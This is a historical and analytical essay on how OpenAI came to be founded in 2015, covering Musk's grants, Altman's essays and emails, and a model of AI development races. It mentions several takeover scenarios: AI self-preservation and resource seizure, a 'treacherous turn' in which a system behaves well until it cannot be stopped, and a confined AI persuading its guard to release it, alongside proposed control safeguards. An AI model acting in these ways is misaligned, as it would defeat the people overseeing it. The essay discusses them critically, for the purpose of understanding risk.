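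Their case for starting early rests only on the claim that the probability of such AI in the foreseeable future is not negligible. They compare this to home insurance, which even a small chance of fire is enough to justify. As a warning against confident denial, they mention the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that they were wrong about AI. That is probably enough to justify a modest research programme, but a much larger commitment, such as a billion-dollar laboratory, would need a stronger argument.

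Russell and colleagues also "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI" that some people had given their agenda. They did not discuss the questions that most concerned OpenAI's founders later that year: who should build advanced AI, whether companies might race to do so, and whether to publish the results.

### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January, four days after FLI announced the letter, CSER (2015) reported that Musk was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. FLI would award the grants, and most of the money would go to technical work.

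FLI credited the letter for Musk's donation. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that researchers' widespread agreement had moved Musk to give. Musk explained, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The researchers had avoided the word "safety", but that is a fair reading of what they meant. Musk probably did not need a letter to persuade him, since he had been warning about AI for months, was already an adviser to CSER, and had just spent a weekend with the people running FLI. The signatures may, however, have reassured him that good researchers would take the money.

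The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that about 300 teams had applied by the end of March for grants totalling roughly $100 million. It invited about a quarter of them to submit full proposals, and on 1 July it announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million. Musk supplied about $6 million of that, in equal instalments over three years. The Open Philanthropy Project, the donor that Lempel advised, added $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

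The largest known award was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre that Bostrom was to lead, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the recipients were Bostrom's institute and CSER, and that the grant would make the institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human machines.

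Other grants were much smaller. Heather Roff, who studied the ethics of war, received $136,000 to work on keeping AI weapons under human control. Katja Grace's forecasting project received $49,310. Together with another small grant, this would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Three projects were on learning human preferences from behaviour. Benja Fallenstein, at Yudkowsky's institute, was to study how to align superintelligent systems with human values. Other winners worked on AI that explains its decisions or notices when it is in an unfamiliar situation.

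GiveWell was impressed by the applicants but criticized parts of the process. FLI had told finalists that cheaper proposals stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the use of large neural networks, was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning was behind the recent breakthroughs, and OpenAI went on to pursue it.

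The average grant gave a team about $190,000 for up to three years of work, only a little more than one person's annual base salary in OpenAI's offer letters that November. Grants of this size could help start an academic field, as FLI wanted, but they gave Musk no influence over the companies building the most capable systems. That may have made a laboratory more attractive to him, but it does not appear as a reason in any email from the time.

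The two projects overlapped. FLI's review panel met in late June to choose the winners, and on 24 June Altman sent Musk his plan for a laboratory. Musk agreed to the laboratory before any researcher had spent his money, so he did not turn to building AI because he had seen safety research fail.

### Did OpenAI come out of the conference?

In the *Full Transcript* of a 2023 episode of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, Yudkowsky recalls a conference about the looming risk of AI disaster that Musk attended. He had hoped that powerful people were finally paying attention, but "what came out of that conference, well, was OpenAI", which he considered close to the worst possible response. He does not name the conference, but he almost certainly means Puerto Rico, because he dates his disappointment to 2015 and he and Musk had taken part in the same Sunday session in San Juan.

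Yudkowsky also says that Musk chose a plan that sounded like openness and progress because Musk's friends were calling him a Luddite for worrying about AI. He doesn't say how he knows this. He witnessed the conference but had no part in planning OpenAI, and he was speaking eight years later about an outcome he deplored. His account is weak evidence of Musk's reasons, though it is good evidence of what Yudkowsky had hoped for and how badly he felt let down.

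In a February 2023 post quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk gave a different explanation, that OpenAI was created "to serve as a counterweight to Google". This is also a late recollection, and he wrote it while attacking OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. But in 2015 Altman gave the same reason in his first email.

The timing does not fit well with any claim that the conference directly caused OpenAI. Altman sent the earliest email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which proposed a laboratory, twenty weeks after the meeting ended. He had not been in Puerto Rico, and he did not mention the conference. If Musk had come home from San Juan with his own plan for a laboratory, he would probably have been the one to propose it. Unrecorded conversations could change this picture, but we do know that Musk gave $10 million to other people's research in the two weeks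 after the conference.

The conference cannot have given Musk his fear of AI, because he had voiced it in public the previous summer. If anything, the meeting was a high point of cooperation between Musk and DeepMind, whose founders helped to organise it and signed the same letter as he did. The rivalry with Google that dominates the later emails does not appear in anything the conference produced.

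The conference more plausibly helped by bringing people together. Musk and Sutskever were both there for the weekend, and Fortune (2023) reported that Musk later persuaded Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI. Neither the programme nor the photograph shows whether they talked in San Juan. Even if they did not, anyone looking for a first-rate neural-network researcher who took the long-term questions seriously could now find one on a list of 77 names. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also attended and later led work at OpenAI on making AI do what people intend. Musk already knew Hassabis and Bostrom, so the meeting mattered less for those relationships.

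The best argument for the conference's influence is that it made the subject more respectable. A year earlier, researchers who talked about controlling superhuman machines risked looking foolish. After January 2015, they could point to Hinton's and LeCun's signatures, an article by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook, and a source of grants. Some of this would have happened anyway. Stanford had already started a hundred-year study of AI that included loss of control among its topics, and the AAAI panel had recommended more research years earlier. But the 300 applications submitted at short notice suggest that many academics were already interested and had been waiting for funding.

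The letter had made it respectable to study how AI might go wrong. This probably made it easier for OpenAI to recruit people while talking openly about safety, although it is hard to say by how much. A researcher who wanted to build AGI could already do that at DeepMind, with Google's funding.

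## Altman's essays on machine intelligence

Altman missed the conference in San Juan. Less than two months later, on 25 February 2015, he posted *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog. In it he argued that people should fear superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), a much blunter warning than the open letter's. In part 2 he set out what governments should do about it. The essays are the fullest account Altman gave of his views on AI before he suggested a laboratory to Musk on 25 May, and he does not mention starting one in either.

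Altman promised part 2 for the following day, but it appeared later, most likely between 2 and 6 March. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*, published the same day as part 2, describes part 1 as a post from "last week". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), published on Friday 6 March, dates part 2 to that same week.

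### Why Altman thought people should be afraid

Altman had planned to write only the essay on regulation. When he showed drafts to a few people, he realised that he first had to explain why SMI was dangerous at all.

Altman's account of the danger closely follows Bostrom's. He argues that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and a machine trying to preserve itself might be safer without us. He compares this to washing our hands, which we do without ill will towards the bacteria. Acquiring resources and self-preservation are two of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, and Altman calls *Superintelligence* the best thing he has seen on the topic.

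Altman also draws on his experience as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory. Most AI programs are designed to optimise what he calls a fitness function, a measure of how well they are doing. He learned at Stanford that programs often do well on this measure in ways nobody predicted. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the paperclip problem on a small scale in real programs.

Altman expects that someone will eventually tell a program to "survive and reproduce". Bostrom treats survival mainly as a means to a machine's other ends, but Altman thinks a person might choose it as the goal. He writes that if humans are no longer the fittest species, our disappearance is "the system working as designed", and that he wants to fight it because he is a human programmed to survive. This is an odd reason, because it makes extinction bad for the losing side without explaining why a world of machines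 would be worse than a world of people. In part 2 he even lists SMI as a possible "descendent of humanity" among the hopeful outcomes.

Altman also adds a remark of his own about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. One of his four favourite explanations is that biological life always builds machine intelligence, which destroys its makers and then hides. The hiding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because a machine that killed its makers for their resources would presumably go on to collect more, and so should be easier to see than they were.

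On timing, Altman argues mostly for uncertainty. He describes progress in machine intelligence as a "double exponential" that could look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". An ordinary exponential doubles at each step (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), while in a double exponential each number might be the square of the one before (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536). Altman's reason is that human-written programs and computing power are improving exponentially, and that self-improving software will too. But multiplying two exponentials only produces a faster exponential:

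e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a+b)t)

To get a double exponential, one process has to speed up the other. Suppose, for example, that a system's intelligence I improves at a rate proportional both to I and to computing power, which grows exponentially for separate reasons:

dI/dt = k × e^(gt) × I

In that case, *I* grows double-exponentially. In Bostrom's terms, this requires recalcitrance to stay constant as the system gets smarter, an assumption that critics like Bengio doubted. Altman does not defend this assumption, though he allows in a parenthesis that progress might be so gradual that people barely notice.

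His better argument is that nobody understands human intelligence well enough to say how far away machine intelligence is. Human brains look a lot like chimpanzee brains but can do far more, so a small change may sometimes make a huge difference. Some neuroscientists suspected that a single algorithm underlies all intelligence, and this idea had made Altman's undergraduate adviser excited about AI again. "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away," he writes. He concedes that the field had made little progress on learning and creativity in forty years, and that its successes had come mostly from basic search with a lot of computing power.

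Altman leaves out Bostrom's treacherous turn, which is the main reason for solving the control problem before building the machine. Someone who accepts everything in Altman's first essay could still hope to build a system, watch it closely and fix what goes wrong.

### Five proposals for governments

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on the US and all other governments to regulate the development of SMI. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first SMI seemed likely to matter a great deal. He did not say who the good guys were. He usually thought governments regulated technology too much, but made an exception where human survival was at stake. He also thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust and would need a new agency to regulate SMI.

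Altman thought malicious people might use machine intelligence to wreck financial markets or air traffic control, or a system might behave unpredictably without anyone intending harm. He expected the first serious dangers to come from people and machines working together, and so put more weight on misuse than Bostrom did.

Altman's first proposal was to monitor progress. Governments would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but could keep their methods secret. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute and had read Altman's drafts, thought some monitoring was feasible at the time. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, suggested tracking about 500 AI researchers, a group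 that would probably include the 150 most talented. He wrote that a lot of people in AI would notice if Hinton or "even the much younger Ilya Sutskever" went underground. He doubted this would still work in 30 to 60 years, when there would be many more serious projects.

Altman's second proposal was to require safeguards against accidents. Past a certain point in development, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, get a person to approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He was not optimistic that these measures would prevent anything except accidental errors. He considered people the weak link, citing thought experiments in which a confined AI persuades its human guard to release it.

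He therefore wanted a huge programme of technical research on safeguards to start immediately, and described this work as "almost entirely separate" from what AI researchers were already doing. Taken at face value, that supports funding safety research but gives little reason to found another laboratory to do ordinary AI research.

The third proposal was the strangest. Altman wanted the law to require that the first SMI:

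- cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity;
- detect any other SMI under development, but do nothing about it;
- have no other effect on the world.

Altman acknowledged that nobody knew how to implement any of this. Even if somebody did, the first SMI would be very expensive and could only detect other SMIs, so it is unclear why a company would pay to build it. The rules are also hard to reconcile. Altman refers to Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law" of robotics, which in Asimov's stories forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. A machine that followed the original law could not simply watch someone else build a dangerous rival, as Altman's rules require. Altman presumably wanted to stop the first SMI from seizing power in the name of safety. His rule would do that, but it would also give up the protection that a safe first SMI might offer against later ones.

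Fourth, governments would give plenty of research money to groups that complied with the rules, especially those working on safety. Fifth, governments would develop a long-term plan for living alongside SMI, though Altman thought this could wait. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

Altman expected these rules to be enforced largely through investors, because most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. A lone inventor in a garage might ignore the rules, but Altman thought a well-funded group of very smart people was more likely to succeed, probably with American companies involved. He did not worry that "a little bit of regulation" would drive the work abroad, given how far ahead those companies were.

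Altman also wanted to slow innovation as little as possible. Bostrom had hoped that superintelligence would arrive later and that fewer projects would compete to build it, whereas Altman wanted to hold back only the wrong developers. Developers who believed their own intentions were good could therefore support his whole programme and still build superintelligence.

### "Probably still decades away"

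Altman wrote that few people were discussing what to do about SMI partly because it was "probably" decades away. This is consistent with part 1, where he had called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that SMI would be dangerous but was either impossible or definitely very far off, because he was objecting to the certainty of that view.

In a footnote, Altman suggested estimating a date by working out when computers will be able to simulate the signals in a human brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumed that the average neuron fires five times a second, which gives about 500 trillion signals a second. The calculation covers only hardware, and Muehlhauser thought researchers would probably have enough computing power before they knew how to build AGI.

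Altman was impressed by algorithms that could caption photographs of complex scenes, and by software that beat people at video games it had never seen before, using only the screen and the controls. The game-playing software was DeepMind's, but Altman does not name DeepMind or Google in either essay, although he put Google at the centre of his email to Musk in May. If he already saw Google as the main danger in March, he did not say so in his public writing.

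### The people who read his drafts

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two essays. At least three of them had a serious interest in the risks of AI: Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was building up the Open Philanthropy Project, which later added to Musk's grants. Amodei was then at Baidu, and Altman singled him out in the thanks as "especially Dario".

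The others included Paul Buchheit and Geoff Ralston, both partners at Y Combinator, and Patrick Collison, who ran Stripe, where Brockman still worked. So by the end of February Altman was in touch with people who had thought about AI risk for years, and at least one of them knew modern neural networks well.

The list shows that Altman could learn about these ideas without relying on Puerto Rico or Musk. It also makes it harder to believe that he misunderstood the case for caution, since he could have asked Muehlhauser any question about it. The list does not show what each reader contributed or how long Altman had known them.

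### Two other essays of that winter

Altman had already written about machine intelligence in February, shortly before part 1, in *The Software Revolution*. He worried mainly that software would destroy jobs and give great power to small groups. He thought people had learned the wrong lesson from the atomic bomb. Bombs are hard to make because enriching uranium has usually taken the resources of a nation, but an AI that could end human life might need only a few hundred people in an office with laptops. This is hard to reconcile with the monitoring he proposed a few weeks later, because such a small group would be easy to miss.

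*The Software Revolution* comes closer to a case for building AI than either of the later essays. Altman wrote that we cannot try to stop technological progress, and that the best strategy was to pass sensible safeguards while keeping the good side ahead of the bad. He suggested that if people could build a bad AI, they might also be able to build "a good AI that stops the bad one", though by March he wanted the law to forbid the first SMI from stopping any other AI. He was astonished that nobody was making a serious effort against the dangers of AI and synthetic biology. In *YC President Sam Altman The Software Revolution*, a discussion on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, one reader welcomed the attention to AI safety but thought Altman's strategy "seems... inadequate".

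The most widely read popular essay on AI that winter was probably *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), by Tim Urban, who wrote the blog *Wait But Why*. He published the first of its two parts on 22 January. That part had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second came out, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum also titled *The AI Revolution*. Urban's main example is Turry, a machine that practises writing notes by hand and becomes superintelligent, with disastrous results for humanity.

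Muehlhauser broadly agreed with Urban, but published a long list of corrections on 20 May. Urban had written that most current models for getting to AGI involve a system improving itself, to which Muehlhauser replied, "They do? Says who?" Muehlhauser expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, when self-improvement would take over. He also thought Urban had made the worried camp sound too optimistic, since many of its members were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction.

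Muehlhauser's most important correction to Urban was about the order of work. Urban had described developers who get an AI working first and plan to make its goals safe later. Muehlhauser compared this to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert would fail because Windows wasn't designed for that. To succeed, the expert would have to start from a system that others had spent decades designing to be secure. If AI is similar, a laboratory that builds the most capable system it can and adds safety afterwards may end up with a system it cannot make safe. Muehlhauser later added a note that researchers disagree a great deal about how hard the problem is. Five days after the post, Altman, whose drafts Muehlhauser had read, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk.

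Musk knew Urban's blog by that spring. In Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs*, Urban recalls that Musk "caught wind of the blog" and invited him to write about his industries. Muehlhauser mentions the resulting series, so it had started by 20 May. Musk had probably come across Urban's AI essays too, but he already knew Bostrom's arguments from Bostrom himself and had little to learn from a popular version. FLI, which Musk funded, did not recommend the AI essays until June, when Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, called them a "perfect primer for the layperson". Altman recommends Bostrom in his own essays and does not mention Urban. Urban's AI essays probably did more to prepare the public for OpenAI than to persuade its founders.

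### Conviction or positioning?

Many readers have taken Altman's essays as an honest statement of his views, because he wrote them before he had an AI company to promote or protect. Some critics in the AI safety movement suspect he was paying lip service to their concerns to win over people who might otherwise have opposed him, though some of these critics think he was probably worried as well.

Several details suggest that Altman was sincere. He invested in start-ups for a living and generally disliked regulation, yet he proposed rules that would have worked by frightening investors. If he was secretly planning a laboratory, he was also asking the government to inspect it, require a person's approval for each step of self-improvement, and forbid its first great success from doing anything useful. His request for more research funding was an obvious place to mention such a plan, or at least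 to say that the good guys needed a new organisation, but he did neither. He also returned to the subject in his next post, *Technology predictions*, a list of mistaken predictions about technology. To quotations from Lord Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford, he added one of his own: "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

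These points are weaker than they look, though. Regulating a technology that is decades away costs an investor little today. Worrying about AI was also less embarrassing in March 2015 than a year earlier, because Musk, Gates and Hawking had all publicly expressed concern by then. Dataconomy described Altman as joining a bandwagon.

The argument that the essays were positioning rests mainly on timing. Altman emailed Musk only about twelve weeks after part 2, and he had already published most of the reasoning behind the email: nobody can stop the technology, the first SMI matters enormously, and a good AI might stop a bad one. Altman has also said since that he wanted to start an AGI effort in 2014. His interest in AI does go back at least that far. In a 2014 post called *AI*, quoted in a discussion on Frontpage, he hoped for a future in which "computers get really good at doing, and humans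 get really good at thinking". He sounded excited about the technology a year before he called it the greatest threat to humanity.

Altman's later writing is more cheerful. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the future could be vastly better than the present. He still put solving alignment first, but he did not mention extinction. In 2015 he had written that the good outcome was "not the default case". By 2025 he had a very large company to run and ten more years of evidence about AI, so the change is weak evidence of whether he meant what he wrote in 2015.

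Altman was probably sincere about the danger and also attracted to building the thing he feared. The positioning explanation is right only if he had a definite plan by February, and the best evidence for one is his own recollection years later. But the essays could have led him towards a laboratory even if he had no plan. He had spent years telling founders to look for important problems that other people dismissed, and he had just described one that he thought nobody was making a serious effort to solve.

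## The emails of May and June 2015: from fear to a plan to build

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk an email headed "question". It is only six sentences long. In it he goes from wondering whether people could prevent AI to suggesting that Y Combinator build it. The exchange is in the court file, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Altman's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

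1. Stopping humanity from developing AI is almost certainly impossible.
2. So somebody will develop it.
3. It would be good if somebody other than Google did so first.
4. YC could recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers, and could use a non-profit so that the technology "belongs to the world".
5. Therefore YC should perhaps start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

Altman put the conclusion as a question. About two hours later, Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation".

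Altman does not mention accidents, extinction or safety in this email. He comes closest when he promises to "aggressively support all regulation". The only danger he names is Google, and he does not explain why. He probably didn't need to, since Musk, according to his own amended complaint, had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. In its court filing answering the complaint, OpenAI (2025) pleaded that it did not know whether this was true.

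### Could anyone have slowed it down?

The emails contain two sentences about whether people could stop AI. Altman told Musk that he had been thinking "a lot" about the question, but he gave no argument for his answer, and Musk did not ask for one in writing. They may have discussed it in person.

Altman does not mention slowing AI down in the email. In March he had wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys", so he presumably thought governments could affect the pace of at least some projects. It is plausible that nobody could prevent AI for ever, since it is valuable and many countries have the computers and the people to build it. It is much less obvious that nobody could have delayed it by ten years, and Bostrom had argued that a few decades of extra work on control would make a big difference.

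The fourth premise also makes the first harder to believe. If hiring many of the best fifty people would amount to a Manhattan Project, the field was very small. Muehlhauser had suggested only five days earlier that somebody could keep track of its 500 or so main researchers. Altman could have replied that it is far easier to hire researchers to build something exciting than to persuade them to stop, and that Google would replace anyone who left. That is probably right, but it is an argument about how hard slowing down would be, and neither man made it in the emails.

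The second premise follows from the first only given enough time. In March, Altman had written that superhuman machines were probably decades away. If he still thought so in May, it is unclear why it mattered which company was ahead in 2015. He might have expected an early lead to last, or become less confident that the machines were decades away.

In the third premise, "someone other than Google" could be almost anybody, including people much more reckless than Google. The argument works only if this laboratory would handle AI better than Google would and if its existence would not make Google more careless. Altman's non-profit structure partly addresses the first condition, but he did not address the second.

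The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent here because it shows that a project started to beat a rival can continue without one. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany turned out to be nowhere near one, and the Americans tested theirs in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

### The plan of 24 June

A month later Altman sent Musk a five-point plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. The mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". In May he had wanted somebody other than Google to be first, and he now wanted that to be the new laboratory.

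Altman called individual empowerment "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He seems to have meant that many people could use powerful AI, so no single owner could dominate the rest. This addresses the fear of a rival's power but does little about the control problem, because an AI that nobody can control is no safer when more people have it.

The plan's only sentence on safety in general is "safety should be a first-class requirement". Altman did not say who would work on safety, or what the laboratory would do if it learned how to build a system before it learned how to control it. A simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, used in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), shows why the second omission matters. Carlsmith compares the most capable AI that a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. The developer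 is safe as long as the first is more capable than the second. Safety research raises the level the developer can handle safely, and the developer can also hold back the level it builds, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens this restraint and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A laboratory that sets out to be first therefore needs to know when it would hold back.

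Five people would govern the technology. A foundation would own it and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in cases where it was not obvious. The published copy blacks out three of the names, but Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, gives all of them:

- Musk;
- Altman;
- Bill Gates;
- Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay;
- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of the Open Philanthropy Project.

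Four of the five were billionaires and none was an AI researcher, which made them an odd group to put in charge of a "distributed" future. Altman did not say how they would vote or who could replace them. He did suggest that the head of the research team should probably not sit on the board, which would have separated the people building the technology from the people deciding how to use it.

The five-person plan changed over the autumn. In October, according to Field, Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first two members, and they might add three more within a year. On 20 November he proposed giving this job to the non-profit's own board. In the email as OpenAI published it, the board would consist of Musk, Altman, Sutskever and two outsiders, and the bylaws would require its consent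 to release any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

A veto over releases is a check on misuse, but it protects less well against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is too strong to stop. The board would have to judge the system by its behaviour beforehand. None of the three versions explicitly gave the board power to stop the laboratory from building something.

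In May, Altman had suggested "startup-like compensation" if the project worked, which would have given researchers a financial reason to finish quickly. In June he instead proposed a competitive salary plus equity in YC itself. He pointed out that this reward would not depend on what the researchers built, and he thought that would remove "some of the conflict".

Altman left undecided which work to publish as open source, saying the founders would have "an ongoing conversation" about it. The public dispute over that question began only with the launch.

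Altman planned to start small, with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View. He hoped Musk would come by about once a month to talk to them. If Musk had no time for that, his public support would still help with recruiting.

Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". It is hard to know how much he meant by this. By October he was telling Altman that they needed to discuss governance and that it was "critical", so he can't have regarded June's arrangement as settled. The emails also don't match the two sides' legal accounts of the money. Altman did not ask for any in his five points. Musk's original complaint dates his agreement to provide funding to November, but his amended complaint moves it to June, and OpenAI accepted that he made funding commitments that month. Perhaps the two men had discussed money in an unrecorded conversation.

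OpenAI's filing also states that Altman had discussed the idea with Brockman before he proposed it to Musk in May. If so, the May email was less of a passing thought than it looks. But the same sentence of the filing quotes the mission statement as part of the May proposal, and Altman did not send that statement until 24 June, so the sentence is weak evidence of who knew what when.

### The letter that had to wait

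Altman's fifth point was about a letter calling for regulation. According to Musk's amended complaint, Altman approached Musk in early March 2015 for help drafting an open letter to the US government on the need to regulate AI. Musk agreed, and they began asking his contacts in technology and AI to sign. OpenAI admits that Altman and Musk prepared such a letter but denies the rest of that paragraph of the complaint, so whose idea the letter was and whom they approached remain in dispute.

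Musk's lawyers describe the letter as Altman "testing the waters" before he tried to get Musk's money. But Altman had published his essay calling for regulation in the first week of March, and a letter with famous signatures would have been an obvious next step. This simpler explanation fits the timing at least as well.

By June he wanted to hold the letter back. He told Musk they should wait until the laboratory was under way, when he could release it with a message that "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He offered to leave Musk's name off, and he suspected more people would support the letter once it was out. This suggests they had found few willing signatories, and perhaps that Musk had doubts about signing.

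A decent argument for waiting is that governments might take a request for regulation more seriously from people who would have to obey it. But waiting also meant that a new competitor would enter the field before its founders had publicly asked for any rules, and by then they would have employees, a rival and a stake in the rules. Regulation had been the main proposal in Altman's March essay, but three months later the plan was to announce the laboratory first and call for regulation afterward.

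The letter appears never to have been published. Musk's original complaint of August 2024, in the copy on HackerNoon, gives a publication date of 28 October 2015, but this is probably a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's website gives the same date for its own open letter, which accompanied the research priorities of Russell and colleagues. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) shows that the institute's letter actually appeared on 11 January, almost two months before Altman is supposed to have approached Musk. That letter also contains no request for government regulation. Musk's amended complaint omits the date.

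According to the amended complaint, Musk contacted President Obama in 2015 to discuss his concerns, but regulation "never came".

### The other options

Alternatives to a laboratory included regulation, research grants and influence within DeepMind. Neither Altman nor Musk compares these options in the emails of May and June, so any account of why they preferred a laboratory is partly guesswork.

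Musk was already paying for grants, but these gave him no say over what Google built.

DeepMind looked easier to influence than most companies, because its founders had signed the January letter and it was setting up an ethics board. But Musk agreed to build a competitor seven weeks before the board first met. In his defence, Google owned DeepMind, and an outside adviser probably could not have overruled Google on anything important.

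Only a laboratory offered direct control. It was also the kind of solution Altman knew best, since his job was to help people start companies. He and Musk could pursue more than one approach, and Musk kept funding the grants. But when they had to prioritize either the letter or the laboratory, they chose the laboratory.

### A model of the race

Two years earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had set out the model of competing teams that Bostrom later used in *Superintelligence*, where Altman had probably come across it.

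The model has four main ingredients:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
- **Safety (s)** is how many precautions a team chooses to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
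- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. With e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information** is what the teams know about capabilities: nothing, only their own, or everybody's.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

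Suppose two teams with total enmity (e = 1) have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. The second team can beat that by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of success, compared with zero if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3. Its score is then 0.5, which the second team cannot beat even by taking no precautions. The leader's safety level is limited by its lead in capability, which here is 0.3.

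In general, if Δ is the gap between the best two teams, the winner's safety level is

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of the same average size. The average lead is therefore 1/(*n* + 1). With total enmity, going from two teams to three cuts average safety from 1/3 to 1/4 and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, in which the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(*n* + 1)) when µ is no greater than e.

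Their formulas also show what happens when the teams are less hostile. In this table, µ is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capabilities:

| Number of teams | Average safety, e = 1 | Average safety, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The first competitor causes most of the harm, because a team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners. Founding OpenAI would therefore have done more harm if DeepMind was the only serious contender in 2015 than if Facebook or another group was already in the race.

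The numbers mean little, since nobody can measure enmity or place AI laboratories on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the qualitative results also depend on the details. For example, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

The most surprising result is that information reduces safety. With two teams and total enmity, average safety is 1/2 if neither team knows anything about capabilities and 1/3 if both know everything about them. Newer work suggests that secrecy can also be harmful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

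Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and reducing the enmity between them. Altman's plan did the opposite of the first.

### What the founders could say in reply

The model measures only the risk of an accident. If Google were the only developer, built a perfectly safe AI and used it to rule the world, that would count as a complete success. Enmity measures how much the other teams would dislike that outcome, but Armstrong and colleagues do not ask whether the teams would be right to dislike it. If the founders were right to fear a single owner, a second laboratory might be worth some extra risk of an accident.

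The model can be used to estimate how bad Google's victory would have to be. Let g be the value that the founders put on a safe AI in Google's hands, compared with 1 for a safe AI in their own. Assume that Google feels the same way about them, so that e = 1 − g. If they stay out, Google takes full precautions and they get g. If they enter as an equal competitor, average safety falls to (1 + g + g²)/3, and each side wins half the time. The founders should then enter only if

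(1 + g)/2 × (1 + g + g²)/3 > g

This holds when g is below about 0.3, so they would have to believe that a Google victory, even without an accident, would destroy more than about 70% of the value of success.

Musk may well have believed something like that, given what he wrote about DeepMind and "one mind to rule the world" the following February. Altman's email of 25 May is much milder. He wrote only that it "seems like it would be good" for somebody else to be first. Someone who holds the stronger belief will also tolerate a lot of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that governments could reason the same way and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse.

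The threshold of 0.3 generously assumes that Google would be perfectly careful without a rival. A company that does not take the danger seriously will take too few precautions even without a rival, and no company can take precautions that nobody has invented. If OpenAI's founders thought Google was careless, a less extreme view of a Google victory would have been enough to justify competing with it. But DeepMind's founders had at least signed the January letter, and Altman does not accuse them of carelessness in either email.

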